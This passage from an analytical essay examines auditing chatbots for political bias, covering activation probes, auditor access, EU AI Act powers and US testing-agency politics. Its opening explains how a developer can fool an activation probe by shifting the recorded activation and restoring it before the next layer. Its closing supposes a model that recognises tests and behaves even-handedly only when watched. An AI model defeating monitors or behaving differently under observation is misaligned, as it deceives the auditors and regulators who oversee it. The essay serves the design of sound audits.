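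Gaming is the hardest of these problems to fix, because a developer can change the score without changing a single answer. Suppose the company knows that the auditor will record activations after layer 18. It subtracts 0.20w from the activation just before the recording, where w is the probe's direction scaled to length one, and adds the same amount back before layer 19 uses it:

recorded activation = h − 0.20w

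activation passed to layer 19 = (h − 0.20w) + 0.20w = h

The average score falls from 0.20 to zero, but the chatbot's output doesn't change. An auditor with the model's files could notice the extra steps, but not one who only receives recorded activations from the company. Choosing the layer at random after the company has submitted its model would help a little.

A developer can also move the score in less devious ways, such as training the chatbot to use fewer numbered lists. Similarly, the watermark study found that paraphrasing text without changing its meaning removed every detected watermark for two of the three methods, and 98.3 per cent of them for the third. A developer who knows the prompts in an output test can game it too, by training the model on them, but fresh prompts are easy to write.

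To fix the filing, the auditor would measure the offset from nonpolitical answers in the same style, repeat the measurement with probes trained on several kinds of text, and report an error rate from a blind test. Most importantly, the auditor would add paired requests and show which side got worse help. The FTC could then decide whether the company broke its promise without relying on the score.

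### The argument for inside access

The hypothetical auditor could compute a score because the weights were public. For Claude, GPT or Gemini, an outsider can usually only send prompts and read answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should get more access. In its terms, prompting alone is black-box access. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and permission to train the model further, and grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built the model, including the data, instructions and internal test results.

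They argue that auditors can test only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and must therefore guess which ones matter. A developer who knows those guesses can fix the tested cases and leave the underlying flaw. Auditors who can only prompt the system also can't study its components separately, such as a content filter and the model. With white-box access, they can search for failures more efficiently and use further training to bring out abilities that the model normally withholds. The test for withheld effort in Bob's op-eds would need this kind of access.

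Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot will respond differently to users who say they are conservative or liberal. Prompting can only produce examples of it doing so or not doing so. They argue that if no classifier could use the chatbot's activations to tell the two groups apart, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander to them.

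The logic is right, because a model can't respond to a difference it doesn't represent. But the argument will rarely help, because capable models do pick up a user's politics, so the classifier will nearly always succeed.

Later experiments support some parts of the case more than others. In the four-team audit game, only the teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the best tools in AuditBench didn't use activations. Those tools did use kinds of text access that public chatbots often don't offer, such as writing the beginning of the model's answer. For political audits, these results therefore best support demands for flexible prompting and training records.

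### Replies about secrets, security and cost

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit. Such access works on any model, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces results that the paper says are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. "Guaranteed" is too strong when a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Still, a paired-prompt result, unlike a probe score, describes what users receive. The paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access, so it disagrees less with Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest.

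Developers object mainly that weights and training methods are trade secrets, and that a leak could help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do most of their work without taking the weights away. Auditors could develop their code on a mock model, and the developer could then run it on its own servers and return only the results. Or auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, under confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, since AI companies often recruit from one another.

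Withholding the weights isn't always enough to keep them secret, because an outsider could reconstruct them from some products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and somebody else decides. A developer that runs the code itself could also run it on a different copy of the model, so the auditor needs to check that the copy gives the same answers as the public chatbot.

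A political audit doesn't require access to the model's weights. The regulator could send the developer a fixed set of texts and probes and ask for one probe score per text and layer, plus the model's answers, which would reveal far less than the weights. Developing the probe is harder, because a direction found in Llama won't work in a closed model, but the auditor can send the developer training code and labelled texts instead of a finished probe.

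White-box audits mainly require expert staff. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, as a precedent for on-site inspection. No AI regulator has anything comparable. A regulator with only a few such experts will do more good by having them look for dangerous capabilities than calculate partisan scores, unless output tests have already found a political problem that nobody can explain.

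### What the European Commission can inspect

The EU has gone further than the US in giving a regulator access to models. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, including those behind the major chatbots. Under *Article 92* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The office can use this power when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or when its scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

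Activations are not on that list, but "other technical means" is broad enough to include them. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft rules for these evaluations named model weights, internal access and the infrastructure hosting the model.

It is much less clear that the Commission could use these powers to look for a political lean. The Act doesn't require general-purpose models to be politically even-handed. Providers must prepare technical documentation that covers, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data. The office could ask for that documentation and evaluate the model if the reply was inadequate, but a model with a well-documented lean would still comply.

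That leaves systemic risk, which the Act defines to include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. This could cover damage to an election. But the risk must also be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and political lean isn't, because a weak model can lean left or right as easily as a strong one. A model that could manipulate millions of voters would fit the definition better, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Writing a slightly weaker op-ed for Bob almost certainly doesn't qualify. An ordinary chatbot also doesn't count as a high-risk system for influencing elections unless somebody intends it for that purpose, and the rules for such systems don't apply until December 2027.

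The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

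The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that any person or organisation can complain. Somebody could therefore send the hypothetical filing to the office, but it would identify neither a breached duty nor a plausible systemic risk. A whistleblower who submitted the instructions a company gave its raters would provide more useful evidence.

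### Who chooses the probe

A developer that audits itself can choose among many defensible measurements. As an invented example, suppose a model's true offset is 0.10 to the right, and reasonable choices of layer, training texts and neutral texts produce estimates scattered around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 16 per cent of the estimates will be zero or lower. A developer that tries 20 combinations can expect about three of them to show no rightward lean, and can publish one without falsifying anything. A hostile auditor can likewise choose a high estimate and report an offset of 0.25.

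Governments also have preferences about the result. In the US, the natural body to check a disputed measurement would be the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department division that tests AI models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science policy director and the National Cyber Director.

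In November, two anonymous former officials said in an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings. Defenders think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", commissioned a report on risks and would ensure continued US leadership.

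The critics are concerned about safety findings, on cybersecurity and bioweapons for example, where a wrong result is likely to be discovered eventually. A political measurement would be easier to manipulate. An official who wanted to find a left-wing lean could move the neutral point to the right without reporting any false numbers.

The America.gov chatbot illustrates how little outsiders can learn about interference from answers alone. The government launched it on 29 September 2026, using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. At first it contradicted Trump, answering that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot declined "political questions" about the election, Trump's impeachments and his felony convictions.

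The next morning, the chatbot refused to answer Lotz (2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*) but answered colleagues elsewhere. By the time the article appeared that day, the chatbot was again telling Lotz that Biden had won. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings, and the chatbot still contradicted Trump about inflation.

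The White House said it would keep updating the site to provide the "most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The General Services Administration didn't immediately reply to Lotz's question about the chatbot's guardrails. David Nesting, a former government technology official, offered innocent explanations. A borderline political question may get an answer one time and a refusal the next. Gemini and Grok may also differ, and the site can reuse old answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, thought chance was a possible explanation, but that the guardrails might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

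Testers could narrow this down by asking the same question many times, at intervals longer than two hours, from several places. Chance would produce a steady mixture of answers and refusals, while a new instruction would produce a sudden change. A public, dated log of system prompts would show whether officials had added an instruction. Vought's memorandum applies to a purchased model no matter how an agency later modifies it, but the required contract terms bind the vendor and provide no remedy if officials add a bad instruction.

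The best protection for a contested probe is to divide the choices among several parties. The regulator would publish the method before anyone computes a score. People nominated by both parties would choose the neutral texts, and the developer and an outside auditor would each run the measurement. All the results would be published, including conflicting results from different layers and probes. Financial auditing is a partial model, because US law restricts auditors' conflicts of interest and an oversight board holds them to common standards.

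### Five uses, from least proof to most

A regulator should demand more proof that an internal measurement is right when an error would do more harm. An error only wastes some prompts if the measurement is used as a lead for further testing, but a company can lose its contract if the measurement is treated as a verdict.

| Use | What the auditor has to establish | What the filing should contain |
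|---|---|---|
| Finding prompts to test | The method finds failures more often than random selection does | The selection rule, every prompt tried, the answers, and results for a random sample |
| Explaining a disparity already found in outputs | Changing the activations changes the disparity | Paired results for each side, the intervention, control interventions of equal size, and effects on other tasks |
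| Comparing versions | The probe measures the same property in both versions | Exact versions and system prompts, identical texts, a probe fitted to each version, neutral scores, and output tests |
| Supporting a finding of intent | A person chose the change and knew its political effect | Dated settings from the live system, training instructions, the texts behind any steering vector, and testimony |
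| Sole proof of bias | The score reliably identifies unequal treatment in models of this kind | A blind-test error rate, justified neutral texts, an opponent's replication, and successful predictions made in advance |

A regulator can accept a probe today as a way to select requests for testing. Suppose the model treats the two sides unequally in 40 of 200 pairs of requests selected by a probe, compared with 10 of 200 random pairs. The probe has found four times as many failures in the same number of tests. The filing must report the two samples separately, because presenting the 20 per cent failure rate as typical of the chatbot would exaggerate the problem, when the rate in random pairs is 5 per cent.

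Explaining why the model treats the two sides unequally requires an experiment. Suppose Bob's side gets the weaker op-ed in 60 of 400 pairs and Ann's side in 15. If ablating one direction cuts Bob's count to 20 without making other answers worse, and ablating random directions of similar strength leaves it near 60, the direction probably contributes to the disparity. A wrong explanation could lead the developer to the wrong remedy, but it wouldn't undermine the finding of unequal treatment, which rests on the op-eds.

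Comparing versions is riskier because the auditor may report a change that no user has noticed. The auditor should compare offsets rather than raw scores:

change in offset = (new political score − new neutral score) − (old political score − old neutral score)

If a model's score on political text rises from 0.17 to 0.30 between versions while its score on neutral text, such as recipes, rises from 0.17 to 0.29, the offset between the two scores changes by only 0.01. Nearly all of the apparent move to the right also occurs in the neutral text. Even a large change in the offset should only prompt new tests of the model's outputs, since the two versions may not represent left and right along the same direction.

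Evidence of intent has to come mostly from documents. A steering vector in the company's files might come from an abandoned experiment, so the filing should show when the vector was running and which users it affected. A digital fingerprint of the file, taken when investigators collect it, would help prove that nobody altered it afterwards. The vector could then corroborate a message in which a manager asked for more conservative answers.

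No existing political probe is good enough to serve as the only proof. The best argument for ever accepting a probe score alone is that a model might recognise tests and treat both sides equally only while it is being watched. Output tests might then be useless, however many prompts the auditor wrote. But an auditor would first have to show that the probe detects models deliberately trained to behave this way and does not flag balanced ones. Until then, the FTC should send the hypothetical filing back and ask for the chatbot's answers to Ann and Bob.
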